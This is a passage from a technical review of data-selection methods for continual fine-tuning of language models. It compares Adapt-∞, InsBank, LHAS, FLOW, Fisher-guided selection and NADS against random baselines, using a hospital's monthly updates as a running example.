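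The team also replaced the gradient score with perplexity and kept the rest of the method. Final accuracy on MICVIT fell to 64.49, below the 67.29 of random selection, so comparing scores with a running average doesn't make up for a poorly chosen score.

### How Adapt-∞ selects from a growing pool

Adapt-∞ assumes that the operator keeps old datasets and adds each new one to the pool. At the start of every round, it uses the current model to select a training set from the whole pool, so it can bring back old examples whose value has risen.

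The method first computes each example's gradient at a middle layer of the model, compresses it to 8,192 numbers, and groups the examples with k-means, which forms $k$ clusters by assigning each example to the nearest cluster centre and moving the centres until they settle. Maharana and colleagues tried values of $k$ between 5 and 50. They found that clustering by gradients groups examples by the skill they require, whereas clustering by the model's hidden outputs groups them by subject. In a hospital's pool, gradients might put all questions that require a dose calculation together, whatever the drug.

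For each cluster, Adapt-∞ then chooses one of several scores, including perplexity and a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. It divides each score's range into bins and computes the entropy of the distribution, where $p_b$ is the share of examples in bin $b$:

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$$

Suppose a cluster has 100 examples to sort into four bins. If perplexity puts 97 in one bin and one in each of the others, the entropy is 0.17. If another score puts 25 in each bin, the entropy is 1.39, so Adapt-∞ uses that score for this cluster. It then samples evenly across the bins instead of taking only the highest scores, so the selection includes easy, medium and hard examples.

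A score can be evenly spread without being useful. A random score could have the highest entropy, and sampling across its bins would be the same as choosing at random within the cluster. This also gives the method some protection against a poor score, because its worst case is roughly a random selection from each cluster.

Every cluster gets an equal share of the training budget. If the hospital wants 2,000 pairs from 10 clusters, each cluster supplies 200. If one cluster has only 80 pairs, all of them go into training and the other nine clusters fill its 120 unused places. Rare skills therefore make up far more of the training set than they would in a random sample.

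A version called LITE-Adapt-∞ also limits the size of the pool. After each round, it compares the hidden outputs of the examples within each cluster and permanently removes those most similar to others, starting with the largest clusters. Comparing hidden outputs is the right way to find repeated content, but this filter, like others based on similarity, can treat an example about one drug's dose as a copy of an example about another's. The deleted example would then be unavailable in later rounds.

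### What Adapt-∞ achieved

Maharana and colleagues started with LLaVA-1.5-7B and added five datasets in turn, ranging from 3,000 to 2.1 million examples. After each round, they tested skills such as answering questions about images, locating objects and answering text-only questions. Their forgetting rate averages the percentage drops in each skill from one round to the next, counting any improvement as zero. If a skill goes from 80 to 60 and then to 75, the drops are 25% and 0%, so its forgetting rate is 12.5%.

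| Training data in each round | Forgetting rate | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The whole new dataset | 26.0% | 32.0 |
| The whole new dataset, with 10% replay | 6.6% | 43.4 |
| 25,000 examples chosen by perplexity from the pool | 9.6% | 45.2 |
| 25,000 random examples from the pool | 2.1% | 47.2 |
| 25,000 examples chosen by LITE-Adapt-∞ | 1.3% | 49.6 |
| 25,000 examples chosen by Adapt-∞ | 0.9% | 50.5 |

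Random selection from the pool prevented most of the forgetting. By the last round, the pool held almost 3.9 million examples, about 95% of them from earlier datasets, so a random sample was mostly old data. The first two methods in the table also trained on up to 2.1 million examples in a round instead of 25,000, which gave the model many more steps to drift. The fall in forgetting from 26.0% to 2.1% therefore reflects both more replay and less training.

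The perplexity filter selected the same number of examples from the same pool, yet it led to more than four times as much forgetting as random selection. Maharana and colleagues attribute this to selecting too many examples from some tasks and too few from others, which happens when the whole pool is ranked by one score.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the clusters and their equal budgets. Ranking the whole pool by prediction error alone gave a forgetting rate of 12.2%. Applying the same score within each cluster lowered it to 1.5%, and letting each cluster use its own score lowered it only slightly more, to 0.9%. Clustering by hidden outputs instead of gradients raised it to 4.3%. These results suggest that a hospital could use a simpler filter, grouping its pairs by skill and sampling equally from each group.

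The team also tested LITE-Adapt-∞ on text, training Llama 3 8B on five instruction datasets in turn. The forgetting rate was 18.1% when the model trained on each new dataset alone, 5.6% with random selection from the pool and 2.3% with LITE-Adapt-∞. Final average accuracy was 41.8 with random selection and 43.1 with LITE-Adapt-∞.

These gains took a lot of computation. Over all rounds of the image experiment, training on the selected examples took 21 hours on eight high-end processors, and scoring and clustering the pool for Adapt-∞ took another 95.5 hours. LITE-Adapt-∞ cut the total from 116.5 to 56.4 hours, still more than twice the 21 hours for random selection. Maharana and colleagues did not test whether training on more randomly selected examples for those extra hours would have worked as well.

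### Why the two teams disagree about Adapt-∞

When Lee and colleagues tested Adapt-∞, it usually did no better than random selection. The table shows how many points higher or lower its final accuracy was with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Benchmark | 6.25% of the data | 12.5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICVIT | −2.9 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| COAST | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Adapt | −4.8 | +1.2 | 0.0 |

On text, it scored 0.4 points above random selection on Long Sequence and 1.8 below on TRACE. It was 1.8 points ahead in the stream with 19 task changes. The results on the Adapt benchmark are the most surprising, because its data comes from four of the five datasets that Maharana and colleagues used.

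Lee and colleagues argue that methods using k-means clustering select too many examples from some tasks. At any moment, a stream contains much more of some tasks than others, even if the whole dataset is balanced, and k-means then produces clusters of very unequal size. To check their claim, they measured how many more examples each method selected from the most represented task than from the least. The difference was 746 for Adapt-∞, 600 for random selection and 482 for OASIS.

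This can't be the whole explanation. TIVE, which also uses k-means, had an even larger difference of 929, but its final accuracy on MICVIT at 6.25% nearly matched that of Adapt-∞ (64.19 and 64.37). GradNorm, which favours large gradients and uses no clusters, also did worse than random selection on MICVIT at all three sizes. Adapt-∞ also gives clusters equal budgets so that large clusters don't dominate.

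How each team ran Adapt-∞ may matter more. Maharana and colleagues had it choose 25,000 examples from the entire pool at the start of each round. Lee and colleagues write that the competing methods selected a fixed number of examples from each batch, which held 16. At a selection rate of 6.25%, that is one example per batch, which can't be divided equally among several clusters. If they ran Adapt-∞ this way, they removed that equal division, which seems to be the part of the method that helps most. The gap on MICVIT shrank as the number of selected examples per batch rose from one to four, which fits this explanation.

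The tests also differed in what they measured. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the tasks in the stream, while Maharana and colleagues used separate benchmarks for a wide range of skills, some of which appeared in only one of the training datasets. A balanced selection should help more with those rare skills. Lee and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, but Maharana and colleagues report a single figure for each method, so it is harder to judge how much of their 3.3-point lead over random selection was due to chance.

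Adapt-∞ may work well on a large pool and badly on a stream, so the two sets of results are compatible. A hospital that trains monthly and can keep old data is closer to Maharana and colleagues' setting. But each team found that its own method worked best, and neither tested monthly updates of a deployed text model.

### Keeping a bank of fixed size

An operator can keep a limited set of examples and replace some of them whenever new data arrives. *InsBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) maintains a bank of 6,000 instruction pairs this way. At each update, it combines the bank with the new dataset, scores every pair separately for quality and diversity, and keeps the best 6,000.

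To select for diversity, the filter uses affinity propagation, a clustering algorithm that calculates how well each example could represent every other. An example scores highly if it represents many others well and few others represent it well. The algorithm also reuses part of its result from the previous update, so examples that have left the bank still influence which new ones get in. Otherwise, the filter would treat a topic as new just because it had discarded earlier examples of it.

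A separate model grades the quality of each pair. Shi and colleagues rescale diversity $d$ and quality $q$ to a common range and combine them, in one version, as

$$s = (1 + d)(1 + q)^{\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, a pair with a diversity of 0.8 and a quality of 0.5 scores 2.70, slightly above the 2.66 of a pair with a diversity of 0.4 and a quality of 0.9. When $\gamma$ is 2, the second pair scores higher, at 5.05 against 4.05. The team found that giving quality more weight improved performance at first and then lowered it.

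The experiment simulated a growing collection by adding five public datasets, 278,000 pairs in all, in order of release. The bank first held 6,000 pairs from the oldest dataset, Self-Instruct. Only 144 of these remained after the second dataset was added, and only 3 at the end. Losing them was appropriate here because Self-Instruct had the lowest average quality of the five. In a hospital, the same rule could remove nearly all of January's dosage questions because April's letters were better written. The hospital would need to reserve a minimum number of places in the bank for each subject, much like the equal budgets in Adapt-∞.

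After training on the final bank, Llama 3 8B scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on all 278,000 pairs gave a score of 19.07, a random 6,000 pairs gave 17.93, and pairs selected by IFD gave 24.50. The average quality grade was 5.13 for the bank and 3.44 for the IFD selection, which supports the concern that a high IFD often indicates a poor answer. On a test of whether answers follow precise instructions, the bank's advantage for Llama was smaller (40.89 against 40.29 for all the data), and Mistral 7B did worse with the bank than with all the data (29.38 against 35.25).

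A fixed model assigns the quality grades, so they do not reflect what the deployed model has learned. This would be a serious fault if the same model were trained in every round, but Shi and colleagues train a fresh copy of the base model on the bank each time, so earlier rounds do not make any of the data redundant. A hospital could copy this design by training a new adapter from the original model every month. Forgetting would then depend on what had left the bank, because damage could not build up across rounds. However, the experiments did not measure forgetting, and the hospital would have to train on the entire bank each time.

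If the hospital can't keep even 6,000 real pairs, it might be able to store synthetic ones. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) proposes OLGA, which generates a small set of examples whose training gradients match those of the full data. When a new batch arrives, OLGA condenses it together with the existing set. On a measure of accuracy over the whole stream, OLGA scored 6.6 percentage points higher than the best competing method that stores selected examples. The hospital would have to check the synthetic examples for patient details, as it would the replay text that Marek and colleagues' model generated.

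### Selection under years of real drift

The streams in these experiments are artificial, since researchers placed existing datasets in a chosen order. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a Spotify study, used data with real drift: about 10,000 people's listening histories from 2015 to 2025. Its model predicts which song or podcast a person will play next, so the results apply only indirectly to instruction tuning.

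The researchers first trained the model on data up to January 2022 and left it unchanged. They then scored how highly it ranked the item the person played. The score fell to 0.92 of its initial level within a month, 0.88 within a year and 0.69 within three years.

They then updated the model every six months, adding 20% of the new data to the existing training data. To choose that 20%, they computed the gradient of each new listening history and compared it with the gradients of 100 histories from the most recent month. Histories with similar gradients had a higher chance of selection, and after each small group of selections the software lowered the scores of histories resembling those already chosen. The table shows how much of the gap between no updates and training on all the new data each method closed:

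| Selection method | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38% | 42% |
| Similarity of the model's hidden outputs | 55% | 61% |
| Similarity of gradients, with a penalty for duplicates | 72% | 78% |

This is some of the best evidence that adaptive selection can keep working over many updates. Each update used the current model and a fresh sample of recent data, so the filter followed changes in both. The sample can be small, since 1,000 recent histories worked no better than 100 in a test with hidden outputs. A hospital could similarly use 100 checked pairs from the latest month as the target set for an influence filter.

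Gradients took about three times as much computation as hidden outputs, and the two methods in the table also sampled differently, so the better score doesn't explain the entire gap between them. In music data, the item a person plays next is by definition the right answer, but medical data can contain wrong answers. A filter that matches recent data will select more of them if the recent sample has the same errors.

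Matching recent data can also make the selection too narrow. In a separate test, the researchers trained models just once, on a tenth of the data from before 2022. Over the following week, models trained on data selected by hidden outputs achieved 82% of the score of a model trained on all the data, and those trained on randomly selected data achieved 76%. Over the following year, the figures were 86% and 93%. If the hospital expects to go many months without an update, a broad random sample may serve it better than a selection that matches last month's questions.

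## Whether favouring hard examples worsens forgetting

Most adaptive filters, including OASIS and those based on IFD, favour examples that are hard for the current model. Training on such examples tends to change the model most. With a filter that tracks the model well, the hospital's assistant might therefore learn April's guidelines quickly but forget more of January's doses than it would with random selection.

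### Better now, worse later

Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared selection methods over successive rounds of training on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each method picked a quarter of the data in each round, and the team trained a LoRA adapter on it. They measured the score on the current task, the average drop from the best earlier score on old tasks, and how fast the model learned at the start of the next round:

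| Selection method | Current score | Forgetting | Early learning in the next round | Average difficulty | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 8.6 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Largest gradients | 62.4 | 9.4 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Highest quality grades | 61.1 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Most varied | 59.5 | 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
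| LHAS (the proposed correction) | 61.4 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Gradient selection beat random selection by 4.2 points on the current task but caused almost twice as much forgetting. It also needed about 1.35 times as many training tokens as LHAS to reach the same early score on the next task.

Concentration measures how narrow the changes are. It is the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies along their most common direction. If three selected examples have the gradient (1, 0) and a fourth has (0, 1), the concentration is 0.75.

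The methods in this table rank in the same order by forgetting as by concentration, and difficulty does not explain the forgetting. Selection by quality grades picked the easiest examples and still led to more forgetting than random selection, while LHAS picked harder examples than random selection and led to less. On this evidence, hard examples risk worsening forgetting when they all come from the same few skills, and a filter that spreads its choices widely can safely include many of them.

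The damage was greatest when the next round had little in common with the current one, such as when code or safety followed mathematics. Between similar rounds, selecting examples by loss or gradient sometimes helped. A hospital whose April questions resemble March's therefore faces less risk than one that has just added insurance claims.

### Why equal gains can have unequal costs

Yang and colleagues explain the result with the same kind of approximation that describes forgetting, but with future data in place of old data. If the selected examples have the average gradient $\bar g$, one training step changes the loss on the next task to

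$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta - \eta\bar g) = L_{\text{next}}(\theta) - \eta\,\bar g\cdot g_{\text{next}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\bar g^{\top} H \bar g$$

Here $g_{\text{next}}$ is the gradient of the next task's loss before the step, and $H$ describes how that loss curves.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the current task's gradient is (1, 0). The examples in selection A have an average gradient of (1, −0.5), and those in selection B have an average gradient of (1, 0.5). A training step of size 0.1 on either selection lowers the current task's loss by about 0.1, so testing on that task wouldn't reveal a difference between them. If the next task's gradient is (0, 1), the step on A raises that task's loss by about 0.05, while the step on B lowers it by the same amount.

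The argument holds only to first order, because the proof assumes that the steps are small or that the curvature term is similar for both selections. It also doesn't show whether difficulty affects forgetting, since A could be the easier selection. It does show that two selections with the same immediate gains can later lead to different amounts of forgetting, but experiments are needed to find out which filters cause more.

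The proposed correction, Long-Horizon Aware Selection (LHAS), adds three terms to an ordinary usefulness score $u$:

$$s(x) = u(x) + \lambda_1\,c(x) + \lambda_2\,p(x) - \lambda_3\,a(x)$$

The term $c$ rewards examples unlike those selected in the past, $p$ rewards agreement with a small set of examples that represents future tasks, and $a$ penalises repeatedly selecting the same skill or gradient direction. The hospital could compute $p$ from a standing set of checked questions from every department.

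The numbers deserve little weight, however. Yang and colleagues say only that their model is open and has about 8 billion parameters. They list candidate datasets, such as OpenHermes or UltraChat for general instructions, but don't say which they used. Part of the procedure describes how they intended to implement the method, and they don't give the weights of the three added terms. Nobody could repeat the experiment from this description, and it isn't clear how closely the figures correspond to training runs on real data.

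### Training on text the model already predicts well

Better-documented experiments test the reverse, whether training on easy text reduces forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tuned instruction-following models on Python exercises or competition mathematics, then tested them on other tasks, including database queries and science questions.

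They compared three kinds of training text. The first was the dataset's own answers. For the second, the model generated 32 answers to each question and the team kept correct ones, which lowered the average perplexity of the Python answers from 4.83 to 1.16. For the third, they took the dataset's answers and masked every token with a perplexity above 2.5, that is, a probability below 0.4. A masked token stays in the text as context but adds nothing to the loss. The table shows the percentage change in scores for Llama 3 8B:

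| Training text | Other tasks, after Python | Python | Other tasks, after mathematics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset answers | −34.71 | −2.23 | −14.12 | −17.83 |
| The model's own correct answers | +3.09 | +1.55 | +0.31 | +9.55 |
| Dataset answers with hard tokens masked | −0.16 | +3.20 | −0.30 | +6.37 |

The second row is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found about on-policy data. The third suggests that the benefit comes from low perplexity and does not require the model to write the answers itself. Masking also took much less processor time for the Python exercises, 4.5 minutes compared with 16.8 hours to generate and check answers.

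Two further results make the contrast less striking. When the team masked a random quarter of the tokens for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the performance loss on other tasks fell from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the easiest quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Masking the hardest tokens worked best, with a gain of 0.4%, but masking random or easy tokens achieved most of the improvement. Step size also mattered. With steps 200 times smaller, Llama lost only 1.6% on other tasks when trained on the unmasked dataset answers, and its Python score rose by 1.3%. Much of the forgetting in the first row therefore depended on a step size poorly suited to the data.

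The size of the weight changes doesn't fully account for the forgetting either. Training Gemma on answers it had rephrased in its own style changed the weights about as much as training it on the originals (5.78 against 5.69 on the team's measure). Yet performance on other tasks fell by 3% with the rephrased answers and 38% with the originals.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, keep every example and every token but give the easy examples more influence. Their method, FLOW, multiplies each example's loss by

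$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss under the starting model and $\tau$ is the median of these losses. If the median is 1, an example with a loss of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.82, and one with a loss of 3 gets 0.05.

The team trained two models on 395,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics, general knowledge (MMLU) and Python exercises:

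| Model and training | School mathematics | General knowledge | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before training | 24.5 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary tuning | 63.4 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, FLOW | 62.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 26.0 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary tuning | 67.0 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FLOW | 65.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

Here the models did learn a great deal, and FLOW reduced that gain by only about one point while preventing most of the forgetting. This is the best evidence that ordinary training emphasizes hard examples more than necessary. A filter that removes the easy examples increases that emphasis further.

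### What the hard examples contain

Training on easy text can keep a hospital's model from learning new facts. Suppose a new answer reads "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg", and the model gives the number a probability of 0.05. Masking tokens below 0.4 would remove the number from training and keep the rest, so the model would not learn the dose. Wu and colleagues did not test medicine, and their experiments could not reveal this problem. Training on the dataset's answers had lowered scores even on the target tasks, so those models probably had few new facts to learn from them.

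FLOW would still train on the dose, but only weakly if the whole answer had a high loss. Sanyal and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on easy examples would probably harm performance on the new task, and their image experiments show a larger drop. With the ResNet-50 network, FLOW lowered average accuracy on six new tasks from 91.8% to 86.3%, but kept accuracy on the original task at 76.1% instead of 36.9%.

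Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared easy and hard data directly. They continued the pretraining of two models on medical articles and abstracts, which is plain text and not instruction pairs. Each selection contained 4 billion tokens for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 10 billion for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average gain on medical questions and the average loss on general tests, in percentage points:

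| Training text | TinyLlama: gain | TinyLlama: forgetting | Llama: gain | Llama: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text with the lowest perplexity | −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Random medical text | +0.2 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Medical text with the highest perplexity | +1.3 | 5.2 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| Medical text with replay of general text | −2.6 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| Fisher-guided selection | +5.5 | 0.4 | +4.4 | 0.1 |

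Both models learned more from harder text, but also forgot more. Training on the easiest text did not improve their answers to medical questions, though it did help them predict other medical text. The gains from hard text are small compared with the margins of error on single tests, which were 1 to 2 points for Llama and 2 to 4 for TinyLlama, but the forgetting figures are clearer.

One way out of this trade-off is to separate new content from unfamiliar wording. The hospital's model could rephrase each staff answer in its own style, so that only the dose remained surprising. When Wu and colleagues tried this with Llama, it reduced the loss on other tasks to 5.3% after Python training and 1.1% after mathematics. It worked less well on the target tasks, lowering the Python score by 9.6% and raising the mathematics score by 4.8%. Rephrasing can also introduce errors, so somebody would have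 to check the doses again. *Self-distillation* takes the idea further. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes it as using the same model as both a teacher that sees extra information and a student that sees only the question.

Improbable tokens may not all be equally harmful. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes destructive gradients mainly to what it calls confident conflicts. It considers the entropy of the model's prediction as well as the probability of the correct token. Suppose the correct drug has a probability of 0.1. If nine other drugs also have 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.3 and the prediction is merely uncertain. If one other drug has 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 and the training answer contradicts a confident prediction. A filter based on perplexity alone treats the two cases alike.

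For the hospital, the distinction separates new facts from corrections. A question about a new drug should mostly produce uncertainty, while a trial that overturns an established treatment produces a conflict. Giving conflicts less influence might protect old skills, but it would also slow the same corrections that an updated proxy is already prone to reject.

### Choosing new data by the weights it changes

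The last row of the medical table suggests that a filter can avoid much of the trade-off. Zhao and colleagues use the importance estimates from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), known as Fisher information, to choose the training text instead of restricting the weights during training. They estimate the importance $F$ of each LoRA weight from general text, after a short warm-up on medical text. For each candidate document with gradient $g$, they then compute two vectors:

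$$g_{\text{anchor}} = \sqrt{F}\,g, \qquad g_{\text{frontier}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{F}}$$

The anchor vector emphasises weights that matter for existing skills, and the frontier vector emphasises weights that are available for learning new material. For example, if two weights have importances 4 and 0.25, a document with gradient (1, 1) has the anchor vector (2, 0.5) and the frontier vector (0.5, 2).

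The method scores whole sets of documents instead of ranking single ones. In simplified form, the score of a set $S$ is

$$f(S) = \ln\det\Big(I + \sum_{x\in S} g_{\text{anchor}}\,g_{\text{anchor}}^{\top}\Big) + \ln\det\Big(I + \sum_{x\in S} g_{\text{frontier}}\,g_{\text{frontier}}^{\top}\Big)$$

The determinants grow most when a document adds a new direction. In the example, the first document adds 1.66 to the anchor term. An identical copy adds only 0.59, while a document whose anchor vector has the same length but is at a right angle to the first one's adds another 1.66. The software reads the documents once, in a stream, and accepts those that add enough to the score.

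Both terms were necessary. Without the anchor term, TinyLlama's forgetting rose from 0.4 to 5.0 points. Without the frontier term, its gain on medical questions fell from 5.5 to 0.8 points. When the team measured variety with ordinary gradients instead, the gain and the forgetting were both 2.0 points.

It is less clear why the anchor term protects old skills. The formula gives higher scores to documents with large gradients on important weights, but it scores $g$ and $-g$ the same, so a document that would damage an important weight scores as well as one that would reinforce it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the term aligns training with the skills the model should retain, and they observed less damage to the important weights, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that result.

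The comparison with replay also makes the method look better than it is. Fisher-guided selection with 1 billion tokens beat replay with 10 billion on both measures, but replay was a weak competitor because it left the models worse at medical questions than they had been before training.

A hospital that must delete its pairs could in principle use a one-pass filter like this. It would still need reference examples of the skills to protect, because importance estimated from general web text may not cover January's doses. It would also have to re-estimate importance after each round. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on short instruction pairs or over repeated updates.

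### Training a trial model to find what is at risk

A filter for new data doesn't have to protect old skills if other examples do that job. Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, first let the forgetting happen in a trial model, then use that model to choose the protective examples:

1. They train a copy of the starting model on the new task with no protection. This copy, the navigator, learns the task and forgets other things.
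2. They run the starting model and the navigator on a large pool of synthetic examples and score each one by how far the navigator's predictions have moved.
3. They choose 5% of the pool, favouring high scores and variety.
4. They return to the starting model and train it on the new task, with a penalty whenever its predictions on the chosen examples depart from the original ones.

With $p_t$ as the starting model's probabilities at token $t$ and $q_t$ as the navigator's, the score of an example with $n$ tokens is

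$$u(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\; e^{-\gamma H(p_t)}$$

The last factor reduces the score where the starting model was already uncertain. If the starting model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have moved to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37 and the entropy $H$ is 0.33. With $\gamma = 0.7$, as in the experiments, that token contributes 0.29. A token with the same divergence but an entropy of 2.3 contributes 0.07.

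The team trained Llama 3.2 3B on programming examples and tested it on programming and on four general benchmarks. The last three rows of the table use the same penalty and differ only in the protective examples:

| Training | General tests | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.96 | 28.16 |
| New task only | 37.47 | 45.13 |
| With random protective examples | 37.96 | 41.91 |
| With protective examples chosen by perplexity | 38.76 | 42.02 |
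| With NADS | 42.52 | 44.39 |

NADS kept nearly all of the general ability and lost less than a point of the programming gain. On the larger Qwen3.5 9B, ordinary tuning lowered the general average from 63.12 to 57.52, while NADS kept it at 62.21. Random protective examples hardly helped, even though random replay works well elsewhere. One possible reason is that replay normally uses examples from tasks the model has learned, while this pool was a general collection of synthetic instructions, most of which may not have involved the skills at risk.

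A checkpoint from too early in the navigator's training had not forgotten enough to be informative, while one from too late had drifted so far that the selection got worse. The method also requires training twice in every round and running two models over the whole pool, which Zhang and colleagues drew from a dataset of 300,000 examples.

With this design, the hospital's filter for April's pairs can favour hard material, because the protective examples limit forgetting. But NADS can protect only skills that appear in the pool, so the hospital would have to add old dosage questions or synthetic versions of them. If a monthly candidate learned the new material but failed the test because it forgot old skills, the hospital could use it as the navigator without extra training. Zhang and colleagues tested only single rounds, so their results don't show whether small losses would build up over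 a year.

### Whether filters beat random selection

All these methods need to justify themselves against a very simple rival. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (a different group from the developers of LESS), tested six selection methods on two large collections: OpenHermes, with over a million pairs, and the English part of WildChat, with about 440,000 conversations. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and the team repeated random selection five times. The table shows average benchmark scores for four of the methods and for a simple rule the team added, which groups the data by similarity and takes the longest examples from each group:

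| Selection method | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (lowest to highest of five) | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| Longest within groups | 56.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 58.6 |

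None of the original six methods consistently beat random selection. DiverseEvol is the closest to an adaptive filter because it retrains the model between selections and selects examples unlike those already chosen. It did well on Qwen2 but not on Llama.

Qwen2 scored 70.2% on MMLU before tuning. Training on random OpenHermes pairs left it between 67.9% and 68.9%, but training on the pairs with the highest IFD lowered it to 56.7%. Training on the highest-IFD pairs from WildChat, however, left it at 68.0%. The highest-IFD pairs from OpenHermes had very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens, so the hardest examples in a pool may be an odd and narrow group.

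Here too, taking the highest-loss examples from each of many clusters instead of from the whole pool helped, raising the average from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama and from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2. This fits the idea that selecting a narrow range of examples does more harm than selecting hard ones, although clustering slightly lowered the IFD score on Qwen2.

The study puts some methods at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool instead of examples of a target task. No method was significantly better than random selection in their test, but the test seems to pool scores from very different benchmarks. Those scores range from about 33% to 83%, so a consistent gain of two points would be hard to detect.

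Ivison, Zhang and colleagues partly answer the challenge in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025). They trained Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples selected from a pool of 5.8 million. Random selection balanced across data sources averaged 47.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 35.7 for IFD and 36.6 for selecting the examples with the highest perplexity. But RDS+ reached 50.9, about the same as training on the whole pool. This method compares the model's hidden outputs for each candidate with those for a small set of target examples, then cycles through the target examples, selecting the closest match to each.

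Selecting by difficulty worked less well with a larger pool. When the team selected 10,000 examples for each task, IFD's average fell from 38.7 with a pool of 200,000 to 35.8 with the full pool, while RDS+'s rose from 46.4 to 50.5. A larger pool contains more good matches for a filter's target examples, but also more strange examples for a difficulty-based filter to select.

RDS+ needs a suitable target set, however. With Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool, it averaged 76.1, against 74.7 for balanced random selection. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the target examples with a set of difficult chat questions, the average dropped to 67.3. They also found that RDS+ justified the computation needed for scoring only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Below that, using the same computation to train on more random examples worked better.

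An adaptive filter should therefore beat several random draws given the same total computation, including the computation the filter uses for scoring. Random selection was a strong baseline in the Adapt-∞ and OASIS experiments. For a hospital, the comparison also has to test old skills over several rounds, because a filter can outperform random selection in April and still result in a worse model by June.

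These large studies don't settle the question for a batch of 6,000 pairs from one institution. Xia and colleagues found that filters lose their advantage over random selection as data becomes larger and more mixed, but several filters beat it on the smaller, more uniform datasets in the papers that introduced them. A hospital's monthly batch looks more like those datasets, at least until new departments start sending different kinds of questions.

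## Checking that the filter still works

Suppose the hospital's January data contains an answer that gives a drug's maximum daily dose as 40 mg, when the correct maximum is 20 mg. The deployed model and the proxy both train on it. When the same answer arrives in February, the updated proxy predicts it well, so the filter drops it as redundant. The filter has worked as designed, but the deployed model still has the error.

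### What happens to a correction

Whether the filter keeps a correction depends on the correction's length. A ten-token correction, like the new chemotherapy guideline, can score 1.04 with an updated proxy. Lin and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign of an irrelevant instruction or poor data, so their rule would reject this correction. The model and the proxy then keep the error, and the filter rejects the next short correction for the same reason.

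A longer correction can pass the filter. If the question again lowers the log-probability of the right number by 4 and raises that of every other token by 0.4, a thirty-token answer scores exp(−7.6/30) = 0.78, so the filter keeps it as a difficult example. With a proxy that had never learned the error, the same answer would rank lower, scoring 0.66 if the question raised the log-probability of the right number by 1. Training on the correction may fix the model's error. But an answer that wrongly gives the dose as 80 mg contradicts what the proxy learned just as strongly and can get the same score, so a filter that favours difficult pairs lets in new errors as easily as corrections.

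Neither a low nor a high score shows which answer is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, if a model is confident and correct on a long enough input, there is also an input on which it is wrong with a log-perplexity close to zero. Difficult examples aren't necessarily mislabeled either. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports that swapping the better and worse responses in the most difficult 40% of its examples did not restore the model's performance, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem. When a pair contradicts a confident prediction, someone has to check the pair against a trusted source.

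Selecting training data by a model's own confidence can also make the model more confident without making it more accurate. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies models that train repeatedly on their own outputs and reports that this kind of selection made overconfidence worse, although the result comes from a single run.

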